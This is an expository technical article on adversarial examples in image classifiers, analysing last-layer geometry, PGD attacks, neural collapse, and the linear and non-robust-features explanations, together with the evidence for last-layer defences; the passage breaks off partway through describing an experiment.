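# Adversarial examples in feature space: whether perturbed inputs align with the wrong class's weight vector

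## How the last layer of a classifier works and how an adversarial example changes its answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its correct label has not changed. In the standard case, a person sees the same cat in a photograph before and after the change, but a neural network that labelled the original "cat" labels the altered version "truck". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first such attacks on linear spam filters to 2004. It credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with naming adversarial examples and showing that deep image classifiers are just as easy to fool. Stronger attacks have since defeated many defences.

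Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Some attribute them to the classifier's weights, others to brittle patterns in the data, and others, more recently, to the way a network packs many features into few dimensions. Each explanation has implications for the last layer, which turns a list of a few hundred numbers into a label. This layer is linear, so we can work through small cases by hand.

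### From an image to a label

A classifier of the usual kind has two parts. A long stack of nonlinear layers, written φ, takes an input x and produces a vector h = φ(x), the representation. In ResNet18, a mid-sized image network that recurs in this literature, h has 512 entries. A single linear layer then scores every class. For class c it holds a weight vector w_c, with as many entries as h, and one extra number b_c, the bias. The score is the logit:

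logit of class c = w_c · h + b_c = |w_c| |h| cos θ_c + b_c

Here |w_c| and |h| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ_c is the angle between them. The network outputs the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which give the network's confidence without changing the order of the classes.

Angle and length do different work in this formula. Suppose there are two classes and h has only two entries.

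| Case | w_cat | w_dog | Bias of dog | h | Cat logit | Dog logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | cat |
| Longer h | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (6, 2) | 6 | 2 | cat |
| Turned h | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | dog |
| Longer dog weights | (1, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 | dog |
| Bias towards dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2.5 | (3, 1) | 3 | 3.5 | dog |
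| Same bias, longer h | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2.5 | (6, 2) | 6 | 4.5 | cat |

At the starting point, h lies 18.4 degrees from w_cat and 71.6 degrees from w_dog, and the classifier answers cat. Doubling h doubles both logits and leaves the angles unchanged, so the answer is still cat, but its probability rises from 88% to 98%. In *Decoupled Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) saw much the same pattern in a trained network whose representation they had reduced to two dimensions for plotting. The angle tracked the image's class, and longer vectors went with more confident predictions.

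Turning h changes the answer, but dog can also win with h unchanged, 71.6 degrees away from w_dog, if w_dog is long enough. With w_dog = (0, 4), an h between the two weight vectors has to lie within 14 degrees of w_cat for cat to win. *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) states the general rule that the longer a class's weight vector is, the wider the range of angles at which that class wins. A bias has a similar effect, but it matters less as h gets longer, which is why cat wins again in the last case. The smallest angle determines the winner only when the weight vectors have equal lengths and the biases drop out. *Learning Discriminative Features Via Weights-biased Softmax Loss* (2019) also writes out this reduction. A small angle to a wrong class therefore doesn't explain a wrong label unless the lengths and biases are also known.

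One more piece of geometry will be needed. The boundary between the true class y and a wrong class t is the set of representations where the two logits are equal:

(w_t − w_y) · h + (b_t − b_y) = 0

The boundary between classes y and t is a flat surface perpendicular to the weight difference w_t − w_y, so the shortest path across it runs along that difference, not along w_t. In the cat-and-dog example, the shortest path from (3, 1) leads to (2, 2), which is 45 degrees from both weight vectors. Moving h slightly past that point makes the label wrong, even though h is still about as close to the cat vector as to the dog vector.

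### How an attack finds its perturbation

Most measurements of these angles come from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat, frog and truck. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue values of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual rule lets an attacker shift each number by at most 8 in either direction, about 3% of the full range. Papers write this limit as ε = 8/255 because they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1.

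The standard attack within that limit is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs full access to the network, because it uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss L is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and so it is large when the network is wrong. One step is

new x = Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓ L shows, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising it would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each number moves up or down by α. The projection Π then moves any number outside the limit back to the limit. For example, with a limit of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel value that starts at 120 can range from 112 to 128. If its gradient stays positive, the value reaches 128 after four steps and stays there.

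Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took ten such steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, whose measurements are central to the question of alignment. An attack of this kind can reduce the accuracy of a network trained only on clean images (standard training) to 0%. The damage comes from the direction of the steps. In the same experiments, random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the arrangement of the representations.

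The step above is untargeted: it raises the loss on the true label without specifying which wrong label should result. A targeted attack fixes a wrong class t in advance and lowers the loss on t instead, so the formula has a minus sign in place of the plus and t in place of y. If a targeted attack leaves h pointing along w_t, that is not very surprising, because its objective was a high score for t, an objective that an untargeted attack doesn't have.

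In either case, the attacker can change only x. The limit of 8/255 applies to pixels, and the rules set no limit on how much h can change when φ processes the altered image.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over the network's parameters the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

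The inner maximum is the attack, with δ as the perturbation, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, updates the parameters on the attacked images with their correct labels, and then attacks the updated network on the next batch. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with the limit at 8. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Standard training had brought their wide network to 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training made the network only partly robust and lowered its accuracy on clean images. These figures are from 2017 and illustrate the trade-off rather than the best results to date.

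### Neural collapse and the simplex

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the weight vectors and representations of real networks settle into a regular arrangement that is similar across networks. They trained 480 networks from three architecture families on seven image datasets, and kept training well after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. During this late phase, four changes happened together, which they named neural collapse.

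1. The representations of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the average over all classes, approach equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, with those angles as wide as they can be. The technical name for this arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short.
3. Each weight vector comes to point the same way as its class mean. This is self-duality.
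4. The network's answer comes to match a very simple rule: choose the class whose mean lies nearest to h.

In a simplex, the angle θ between any two centred class means depends only on the number of classes, C. The means have equal length, so they still add up to zero when each is scaled to length 1. The squared length of their sum is therefore zero. It also equals C + C(C−1) cos θ, with one term for each vector with itself and one for each ordered pair of different vectors, so cos θ = −1/(C−1). No wider common angle is possible, because a squared length cannot be negative. The angle is 180 degrees for two classes, 120 for three, 96.4 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (a cosine of −1/9) and 90.6 for a hundred. With many classes, even means that are as far apart as possible are nearly perpendicular.

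Collapse also removes most of the complications in the cat-and-dog table. By self-duality, the weight vectors have equal lengths, as the class means do. Papyan and colleagues also show that, for a last layer fitted by least squares, the biases take exactly the values that shift the origin to the average over all classes. Once h is measured from that average, the prediction depends only on which class's weight vector makes the smallest angle with h. This makes collapsed networks well suited to studying angles, but when w_t and the mean of class t share a direction, turning h towards one also turns it towards the other. The angle alone then cannot show whether the attack exploited the classifier's weights or gave the image an internal representation typical of the wrong class.

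Real networks match this picture fairly closely on training images after long training with the classic recipe, but less closely elsewhere. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the collapse did not carry over to test images. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, argue that standard cross-entropy training rarely reaches the ideal because it does not constrain the lengths of weights and representations. A network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits without improving the angles.

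Whether collapse emerges also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers over some 3,900 training runs. Collapse emerged with stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, but not with AdamW, a close relative of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of through the gradient. In one representative comparison, the paper's measure of the gap between weight vectors and class means ended at 0.35 for stochastic gradient descent, 0.29 for Adam and 0.78 for AdamW, where zero is perfect self-duality. AdamW is a very common choice for large modern models, so results from collapsed CIFAR-10 networks may not transfer to them.

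Papyan and colleagues thought that maximal separation between class means helped protect against attack. They ran DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips a label, on 100 test images for each network and dataset. The change it needed, as a fraction of the size of the image, grew by a median of 0.025 over the late phase of training. The gain was real but small, and PGD still fooled the collapsed networks of Su and colleagues. Wide spacing between class means does not help much if changing the pixels by 3% can make φ move h from one mean to another.

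### Three things that researchers call a feature

The word "feature" causes confusion in this debate. NIST mentions the hypothesis that models rely on "non-robust features" that don't match human perception. In that hypothesis, a feature is a pattern in the data that helps predict the label. Pointed ears are a feature of cat pictures in this sense, and so is any faint texture that is more common in cat pictures than in others. Such a pattern exists in the data whether or not any network has learned it.

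In research on the inner workings of networks, a feature is usually a direction in the space of representations. If v is a vector of length 1 and v · h is large whenever the image contains fur, then v is the network's "fur" feature. Superposition, the idea that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, is about features of this kind.

In the literature on neural collapse, "feature" has yet another meaning. Papyan and colleagues call the whole vector h the "last-layer features", and so does Kothapalli (2022) in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the subject. "Feature space" then means the space that contains h.

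The claim that an attack "changes the features" of an image depends on what "features" means. If features are patterns in the data, the claim is that the perturbation has added or removed something that really does predict the label, which is disputed. If they are directions, the claim is that particular internal readings have gone up or down, without specifying which. If "features" means h, the claim is trivial, because h is the last layer's only input and the label cannot change unless h does. A writer can move from the trivial claim to the disputed one without noticing, and calling h the representation avoids at least that confusion.

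### Away from the true class, but towards what?

An untargeted attack succeeds when some wrong class outscores the true one. In a collapsed network, this means that h, measured from the overall average, is closer in angle to some w_t than to w_y. The difference between the two angles can vary widely, as the ten-class simplex shows.

Suppose h starts at the class mean of y and moves straight along the weight difference towards class t. It meets the boundary halfway to the class mean of t, at 48.2 degrees from both weight vectors. Just past that point the label is wrong, and h is aligned with neither vector. If h continues for the same distance again, it reaches the class mean of t and is perfectly aligned with w_t. If the attack instead drives h directly away from w_y until it points the opposite way, h has a cosine of 1/9 with each of the nine other weight vectors, an angle of 83.6 degrees,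 and the nine wrong classes tie. A slight tilt towards one of them would break the tie, and the network would misclassify the image with h nearly perpendicular to that class's weight vector. The angle could be even closer to 90 degrees, since ten weight vectors in a simplex span only nine dimensions and h may have a large component in the remaining 503, which affects no logit.

The loss function offers a hint about which of these to expect. Its gradient with respect to the representation is

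∇ₕ L = Σ p_c (w_c − w_y), summed over the wrong classes c

where p_c is the probability that the network currently gives to class c. An untargeted attack thus pushes h along a blend of weight differences, each weighted by how plausible its class already looks. If one wrong class pulls ahead, its share of the blend grows and the push becomes more nearly a push towards that class alone. This favours alignment, but it does not guarantee it. The attack acts on pixels, and φ may not allow h to move in the direction that the gradient favours. An attack could also stall among several classes, or run out of steps soon after crossing a boundary.

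Su and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments. A successful attack should leave the representation poorly aligned with the true class's weight vector, but it is not clear in advance whether the representation will then align with a wrong class's weight vector.

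## The view that the classifier's weights explain the vulnerability

The oldest of the three explanations requires little more than dot products. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear models. Many researchers had first suspected that extreme nonlinearity was the cause.

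### Many small changes that add up

Take a linear classifier that works directly on pixels. It gives an image x the score w · x + b, and the sign of the score decides between two classes. An attacker who may change each pixel value by at most ε adds a perturbation η, which shifts the score by w · η. Each term w_i η_i in that sum is largest when η_i has size ε and the same sign as w_i. The best perturbation for raising the score is therefore η = ε · sign(w), and

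shift in the score = ε Σ |w_i| = ε m n

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε stays the same however large the image is, but the shift grows with n.

For example, an image of CIFAR-10 size has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, a positive score means cat, a negative score means dog, and a photograph of a cat scores 0.60. If the attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, the score can fall by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 = 0.96. The new score is −0.36, so the classifier classifies the image as a dog. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move the score by only about 0.017, because most of the terms cancel. If the image had 784 values, the attacker could lower the score by only 0.25, and the image would still be classified as a cat.

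The last comparison depends on the assumption that the clean score stays at 0.60 as the image grows. If every extra pixel also added evidence for the right class, the clean score would grow in proportion to n, as the shift does, and a larger image would not help the attacker. High dimension helps the attacker only when the clean score grows more slowly than the shift. With random weights, for example, the score typically grows with √n and the shift with n.

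Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, distinguished 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 99%. This pixel change is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits.

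A deep network has no single w, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss instead: η = ε · sign(∇ₓ L). This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of the kind that PGD repeats. It treats the network as if it were linear around x. A deep network with piecewise linear units misclassified 89.4% of the MNIST images attacked this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Such a crude approximation ought to fail often if networks curved sharply at that scale.

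Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear view to explain transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one network often fools another and the two networks often agree on the wrong label. They proposed that models trained on the same task with similar data learn similar weight vectors, and that perturbations line up with these shared vectors. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep network and showed them to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from learned centres. When the deep network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and the radial basis function network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. The gap supports the linear view, although Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that this view did not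 explain every shared mistake.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but disputed it. According to *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020), its objection is that some linear classifiers do not suffer from adversarial examples at all. It proposed instead that adversarial examples arise where a tilted decision boundary lies close to the data. The growth formula is compatible with this account because it gives the size of the shift in the score, but not the clean input's score.

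*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputed the premise that deep networks behave almost linearly. A network with piecewise linear units divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. The paper found that an image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, with more region borders along the attack direction than along a random one. It treats this as a refutation, but the result only rules out a single linear piece covering the whole attack. The slope of the network's output can stay nearly the same along a path that crosses many borders. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) found that the score of the wrong class relative to the true one rose at a nearly constant rate along an attack direction.

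The argument is still in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the same calculation as the cleanest reason to think that adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls it the first theory to attribute them to excessive linearity, but proposes instead that they arise because the set of inputs a machine assigns to a concept has far too many dimensions. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) calculated exactly how often an attack can succeed without changing the correct label. They found that even in purely linear models, the effect of extra parameters on this vulnerability depends on the regime and the measure of error.

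### From pixel weights to last-layer weights

In Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, w has one weight for each pixel value, which makes 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. A last-layer weight vector w_c has one weight for each entry of h, which makes 512 in ResNet18. Evidence about w therefore doesn't necessarily apply to w_c.

The connection is easiest to see when φ is itself linear, so that h = Ax for some matrix A. The lead of class t over class y is then

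(w_t − w_y) · Ax = Aᵀ(w_t − w_y) · x

apart from the biases. The vector Aᵀ(w_t − w_y) now plays the part of w: it is the last-layer weight difference translated into pixels. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) turns this into a guarantee. The label cannot change from y to t as long as the clean lead of y is greater than ε times the sum of the absolute entries of that vector. For a nonlinear φ, the Jacobian J takes the place of A. This matrix lists how fast each entry of h changes with each pixel value, and it is accurate only for small changes around x.

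Roth and colleagues started from the other end and asked what an attacker would do with direct control of h. They left out the biases, so the log-odds of t against y (the difference between the two logits) are (w_t − w_y) · h. Only one direction in the whole space matters to this number, and their first proposition follows: the best change to h has the form

Δh = α(w_t − w_y), with α ≥ 0

The proof splits any allowed change Δh into a part along the weight difference and a perpendicular part v. Since v does not affect the log-odds, the attacker can drop it. The proposition assumes that the remaining part is still an allowed change, which is true, for example, when the only limit is on the length of Δh.

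In the cat-and-dog example, the boundary is 1.41 away along the weight difference and 2 away along w_dog alone.

With more than two classes, a third class's logit could exceed t's as the representation moves along w_t − w_y. This cannot happen if the weight vectors form a simplex and the representation starts at its class mean, because every other weight vector is perpendicular to w_t − w_y, so the other classes' logits don't change. Real weight vectors are less regular, and the logit of a class that resembles t may rise too.

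### Why a gradient attack comes close to the best direction

An attacker works on pixels, and the chain rule connects the gradient there to the gradient at h:

∇ₓ L = Jᵀ ∇ₕ L

For a targeted attack on a network that is still confident in class y, ∇ₕ L is almost exactly w_y − w_t. The attack therefore lowers the loss by moving the pixels along Jᵀ(w_t − w_y), the weight difference mapped to pixel space by the Jacobian. An untargeted attack starts with a weighted sum of weight differences and approaches the same formula once one wrong class dominates. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, derived the same sum for the pixel gradient and kept only its largest term.

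Without the sign function, a small step of this kind moves h by a multiple of J Jᵀ(w_t − w_y). This displacement never points against the weight difference, since its dot product with w_t − w_y is a squared length. But J Jᵀ stretches some directions more than others, so h usually doesn't move exactly along w_t − w_y. Roth and colleagues compare the procedure to a robotics method that uses the transposed Jacobian to find joint movements that bring a robot's hand closer to a chosen point. They prove that a small enough step in pixels brings h closer to its target, as long as the displacement has a positive component in the intended direction.

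With the sign function restored, a step of size ε changes the log-odds, to first order, by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of Jᵀ(w_t − w_y). This is the 2014 formula with the translated weight difference in place of w, and it is probably the best argument for the view because it links the pixel changes and the movement in feature space through one mechanism. Many small pixel changes add up because they all push h along w_t − w_y, the direction the last layer uses to compute the log-odds.

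### What the view predicts about angles

The prediction is that h moves in the direction w_t − w_y, not that it ends up parallel to w_t. In a ten-class simplex, w_t − w_y makes an angle of 41.8 degrees with w_t. If h follows the ideal path from the class mean of y, it points exactly along w_t at only one value of α. Beyond that value, the angle between h and w_t grows again towards 41.8 degrees. The proposition does not imply that attacks stop at that value, so if they regularly do, there must be another explanation.

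Some alignment with the weight difference is also unavoidable. A second proposition by Roth and colleagues states that when the label changes from y to t, the dot product of Δh with w_t − w_y cannot be negative, because the log-odds of t were at most zero before the attack and at least zero afterwards. Even an angle of 89 degrees between the two vectors would satisfy the proposition. Alignment therefore supports the view only when it is much stronger than the change of label requires and stronger than random noise produces. Roth and colleagues found stronger alignment for attacks than for random noise.

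When h has more entries than there are classes, it can move any distance along the directions that affect no logit without changing the output. Zou, Su and colleagues pointed out in a short 2018 paper, *Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, that every region in which one class has the highest logit therefore extends to infinity. So an attacker can aim at an enormous set of representations instead of a single point.

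Zou and colleagues conjectured that for nearly any two images of different classes, an imperceptible change to the first can make its representation match the second's, except for differences in directions that the last layer ignores. They did not prove this, and even a proof would not determine the angle to w_t, because the differences in the ignored directions could be large.

Even clean images can be far from aligned with their own class's vector. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) measured the angles between image representations and class prototypes, the last-layer vectors that stand for each class. For a ResNet-50, the average angle was 66.8 degrees for an image's own class and 90.0 degrees for the others. In this network, an adversarial example at 65 degrees from a wrong class would be about as well aligned with that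 class as an ordinary photograph is with its own.

Data on which classes get confused give the view some support. In *Towards Interpreting and Utilizing Symmetry Property in Adversarial Examples*, Mei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) counted how often untargeted attacks moved images from one class to another. On CIFAR-10, 32.1% of attacked aeroplanes were classified as birds. The confusion was also nearly symmetric. With PGD on a ResNet-34, the shares in the two directions differed by at most 0.1 for 91% of class pairs. The most frequently confused pairs were those whose weight vectors had the highest cosine similarity, which is also symmetric. But these pairs, such as automobile and truck, also look alike. Similar images could produce both the similar weight vectors and the confusion, so this pattern does not show that the weights cause the confusion.

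### Changing the last layer

If the weights are to blame, a better last layer should help. Xu, Li and Yang (2020), in *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer*, reasoned that an h in the middle of its class's region must turn through about half the angle between two weight vectors before the label changes. They therefore wanted the smallest of those angles to be as large as possible. Their theorem states that for K weight vectors of equal length s, in a space of at least K − 1 dimensions, this happens exactly when

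w_i · w_j = −s²/(K − 1) for every pair i ≠ j

These vectors form a simplex. The squared-length argument that fixes the angle of a simplex also rules out unequal angles, because the largest cosine must be at least the average. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget, proves the same optimality for class means.

Xu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for any departure from these dot products. They also replaced the usual ReLU at the end of φ, which outputs no negative numbers, with tanh. Tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so the network cannot lower its loss just by lengthening h. On CIFAR-10, their network classified 94.1% of clean images correctly and 78.4% under a 20-step PGD attack, without adversarial training. The adversarially trained network in their comparison classified 47.0% of images correctly under attack.

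Pang and colleagues kept adversarial training but changed the logits. They scaled h and every weight vector to length 1 and dropped the biases, so that each logit became a cosine. During training they also subtracted a margin of 0.2 from the cosine of the true class, which pushes the network to separate that class from the others by a wider angle. Part of their reasoning was that normalizing h makes attacks stronger, which gives adversarial training harder examples. Without biases, changing the length of h cannot change the predicted label, so it doesn't help the attack. When they attacked a network with standard training, scaling h to length 1 inside the attack's loss lowered accuracy after two PGD steps from 50.4% to 33.8%.

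Both remedies look weaker under tougher tests. Mei and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has become a standard check. According to Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, 48 of 49 defences were less robust under AutoAttack than originally reported. The table compares accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations limited to about 8/255.

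| Change to the last layer | Attack | Adversarial training alone | With the change | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | PGD, 20 steps | 47.0% | 78.4% | Xu and colleagues |
| Weight penalty | AutoAttack | 39.8% | 41.1% | Mei and colleagues |
| Length-1 vectors and margin | PGD, 20 steps | 54.0% | 59.4% | Pang and colleagues |
| Length-1 vectors and margin | PGD on the new training loss, 20 steps | 54.0% | 55.3% | Pang and colleagues |
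| Length-1 vectors and margin | Attack on the representation | 52.4% | 52.9% | Pang and colleagues |
| Length-1 vectors and margin | AutoAttack | 39.8% | 42.2% | Mei and colleagues |

The 54.0% in the third row is for ordinary PGD, and the fourth row repeats it because the new loss does not apply to the original network. The networks differ between papers, so only figures within the same row can be safely compared. Within rows, a gain of 0.5 to 2.5 points remains once the attack suits the defence.

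The weight penalty did worst against black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs. In Mei and colleagues' tests, networks trained with the penalty kept 18% to 34% accuracy under these attacks, while adversarially trained networks kept 51% to 70%. An attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that doesn't, so the 78.4% accuracy that Xu and colleagues reported under PGD probably means that PGD missed existing adversarial examples. The black-box figures are also lower than the penalty's AutoAttack result, which suggests that the two tests used different limits or different training. Clean accuracy in the AutoAttack test was only 84.8%, so the penalty was probably combined with adversarial training.

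*3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further and builds the simplex in from the start. It classifies point clouds, which are sets of three-dimensional coordinates that describe an object's shape, and replaces the learned last layer with a simplex that training can rotate but not deform. One loss pulls each h towards the weight vector of its class, and another pushes it away from the nearest wrong class mean. Average accuracy under five attacks rose from 27.2% to 80.9% for DGCNN, one of three networks tested. For PointNet, another of the three, a fixed simplex layer alone accounted for 38.1 of the 39.3 points gained and lowered accuracy on clean data by 0.6 points.

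These are very large gains for a method without adversarial training, and what happened to the weight penalty is a reason for caution. The nine attacks in the study all predate the defence. The gradient of the main loss also shrinks to zero as h aligns with its weight vector, so an attack that tried to increase this loss from a well-fitted example would have almost no gradient to follow. Huang and colleagues report that the method has trouble with unbalanced data and with pairs such as desk and table, whose shapes are so similar that people might confuse them.

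*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) adds a simplex penalty to adversarial training on data where some classes are rare. It proves that a larger minimum angle between weight vectors gives a larger certifiable margin.

Li and colleagues first trained small MNIST networks with stronger and weaker penalties on the size of the weights. Networks with larger weights were more confident under attack, but the accuracy curves kept crossing, so the experiment did not link the loss of accuracy to linearity. In a more radical test, they replaced the linear layer with two alternatives that have no linear weights, a probabilistic neural network and a density estimator. With these, accuracy under attack levelled off well above that of the linear layer, and confidence fell as the attack grew stronger.

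Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from this. The new layers changed the linear weights but also removed the requirement that the class probabilities add up to 1. Li and colleagues also chose the one-step fast gradient sign attack because it is weak and would leave visible differences between models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that, in a related design on ImageNet, a last layer based on distances reacts less to changes in h, which helps robustness but makes it harder to tell classes apart.

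### Why does a tiny input change move the representation so far?

The main objection is that this explanation starts at h rather than at the pixels. Roth and colleagues treat φ as a black box and acknowledge that it is hard to say whether an attacker can achieve the ideal change in h by changing pixels. They also leave open which properties of a network's architecture make this possible. An account of the last layer can identify the direction in which h should move, but it doesn't explain why a 3% change in the pixels moves h far enough to change the predicted class, which has always been the puzzle about adversarial examples.

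Khan and colleagues combine the two parts in a theorem. Suppose the label stays the same for every representation within a distance r of h, and the map φ stretches distances near x by at most a factor L. Then the label stays the same for every input within r/L of x. A well-designed last layer raises r, but if L is a thousand, the guaranteed distance r/L is still small.

There is also an upper limit on r. Suppose the class means have length 1 and the weight vectors match them. If ten class means are perpendicular to each other, each lies 0.707 from its nearest boundary. In a perfect simplex the distance is 0.745, about 5% more. Longer class means would increase the distance, but scaling up h scales up L by the same factor. Perfect spacing therefore cannot add much robustness, which is consistent with the small gains that remained under AutoAttack.

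Khan and colleagues tested this by combining each of three last layers with each of two versions of φ. The last layers were a linear layer, a linear support vector machine and a layer that picks the nearest learned prototype. One φ was trained normally, and the other was trained with an added penalty whenever random noise around a training image moved h too far. On MNIST, under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.20, accuracy essentially collapsed for every model with the ordinary φ. The prototype layer kept about 52.9% accuracy with the φ trained under the penalty. Because the penalty acts only on sampled noise, this robustness is empirical, not guaranteed.

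Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar limit in 2014. They tried training on perturbed hidden layers, and their best results never involved perturbing the final hidden layer. A linear layer cannot resist perturbations of its own input, so any resistance has to come from φ.

Defenders of the linear view can reply that φ may not need to be unusual. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that untrained convolutional networks with random weights already have adversarial examples close to almost any input. For an input x with d values, most of them not close to zero, a change of length on the order of |x|/√d is enough, and a single gradient step finds it with probability at least 95%. A random linear classifier needs a change of the same order, so by this measure depth adds little protection.

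Their proof follows the linear argument closely. The gradient is Jᵀu, where u is the vector of the last layer. With high probability, three things hold:

1. The output has size at most a.
2. The gradient at x has length at least C.
3. Within a distance 2a/C of x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C then lowers a positive output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The theorem covers two-class networks with a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU networks.

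The reply explains why labels can flip easily, but not why h would move far. In a random network, h starts out nearly perpendicular to u because no training has aligned them, so a slight turn can change the sign. Daniely and Mehalel also show that each random layer stretches its input by at most a constant factor, so a small change in x produces only a modest change in h. In a trained and collapsed network, h starts close to its class mean and has to turn through 48.2 degrees to reach the boundary in a ten-class simplex. For a small perturbation to turn h that far, training must have made φ far more sensitive in some directions than random weights would, and the last layer's weights alone do not show what those directions correspond to in the image.

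## The view that adversarial examples exploit real but brittle features of the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these sensitive directions correspond to patterns that actually predict the label. People cannot see these patterns, but a network learns them along with visible features such as ears and tails, because standard training rewards only accuracy. A small perturbation can then reverse the faint patterns while leaving the ears and tails in place.

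### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With E for the average over the data, the feature is

ρ-useful if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

γ-robustly useful if E[ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

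A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It predicts the label on clean images, but an attacker can reverse the correlation.

Suppose a classifier receives only two independent measurements of each animal, its outline and its texture, and an attacker can shift each by up to 0.2.

| | Outline | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Average for cats (y = +1) | 1 | 0.1 |
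| Average for dogs (y = −1) | −1 | −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy when used alone | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Usefulness on clean data | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under the worst shift | 0.57 | −0.89 |

Texture is the more useful feature, but it is non-robust. If both measurements follow bell curves, the most accurate classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for outline and 40 for texture. A typical cat scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5 before the attack and 0.8 − 40 × 0.1 = −3.2 after it, so the classifier's label changes from cat to dog. A classifier that used only outline would still label it a cat, but its accuracy on clean data would be 84.1% instead of 98.7%.

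Ilyas and colleagues analyse this kind of problem in general and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. For example, a shift of 0.2 is small by the attacker's measure but is four standard deviations of texture.

The definitions also fit the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. A linear feature w · x is non-robust when the largest shift an attacker can cause, ε Σ |w_i|, is greater than the feature's usefulness. The new claim is that this feature predicts the label on clean images.

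### Training a new network on relabelled adversarial examples

The main experiment tests whether perturbations contain anything that helps to classify ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 it has five steps.

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the standard way.
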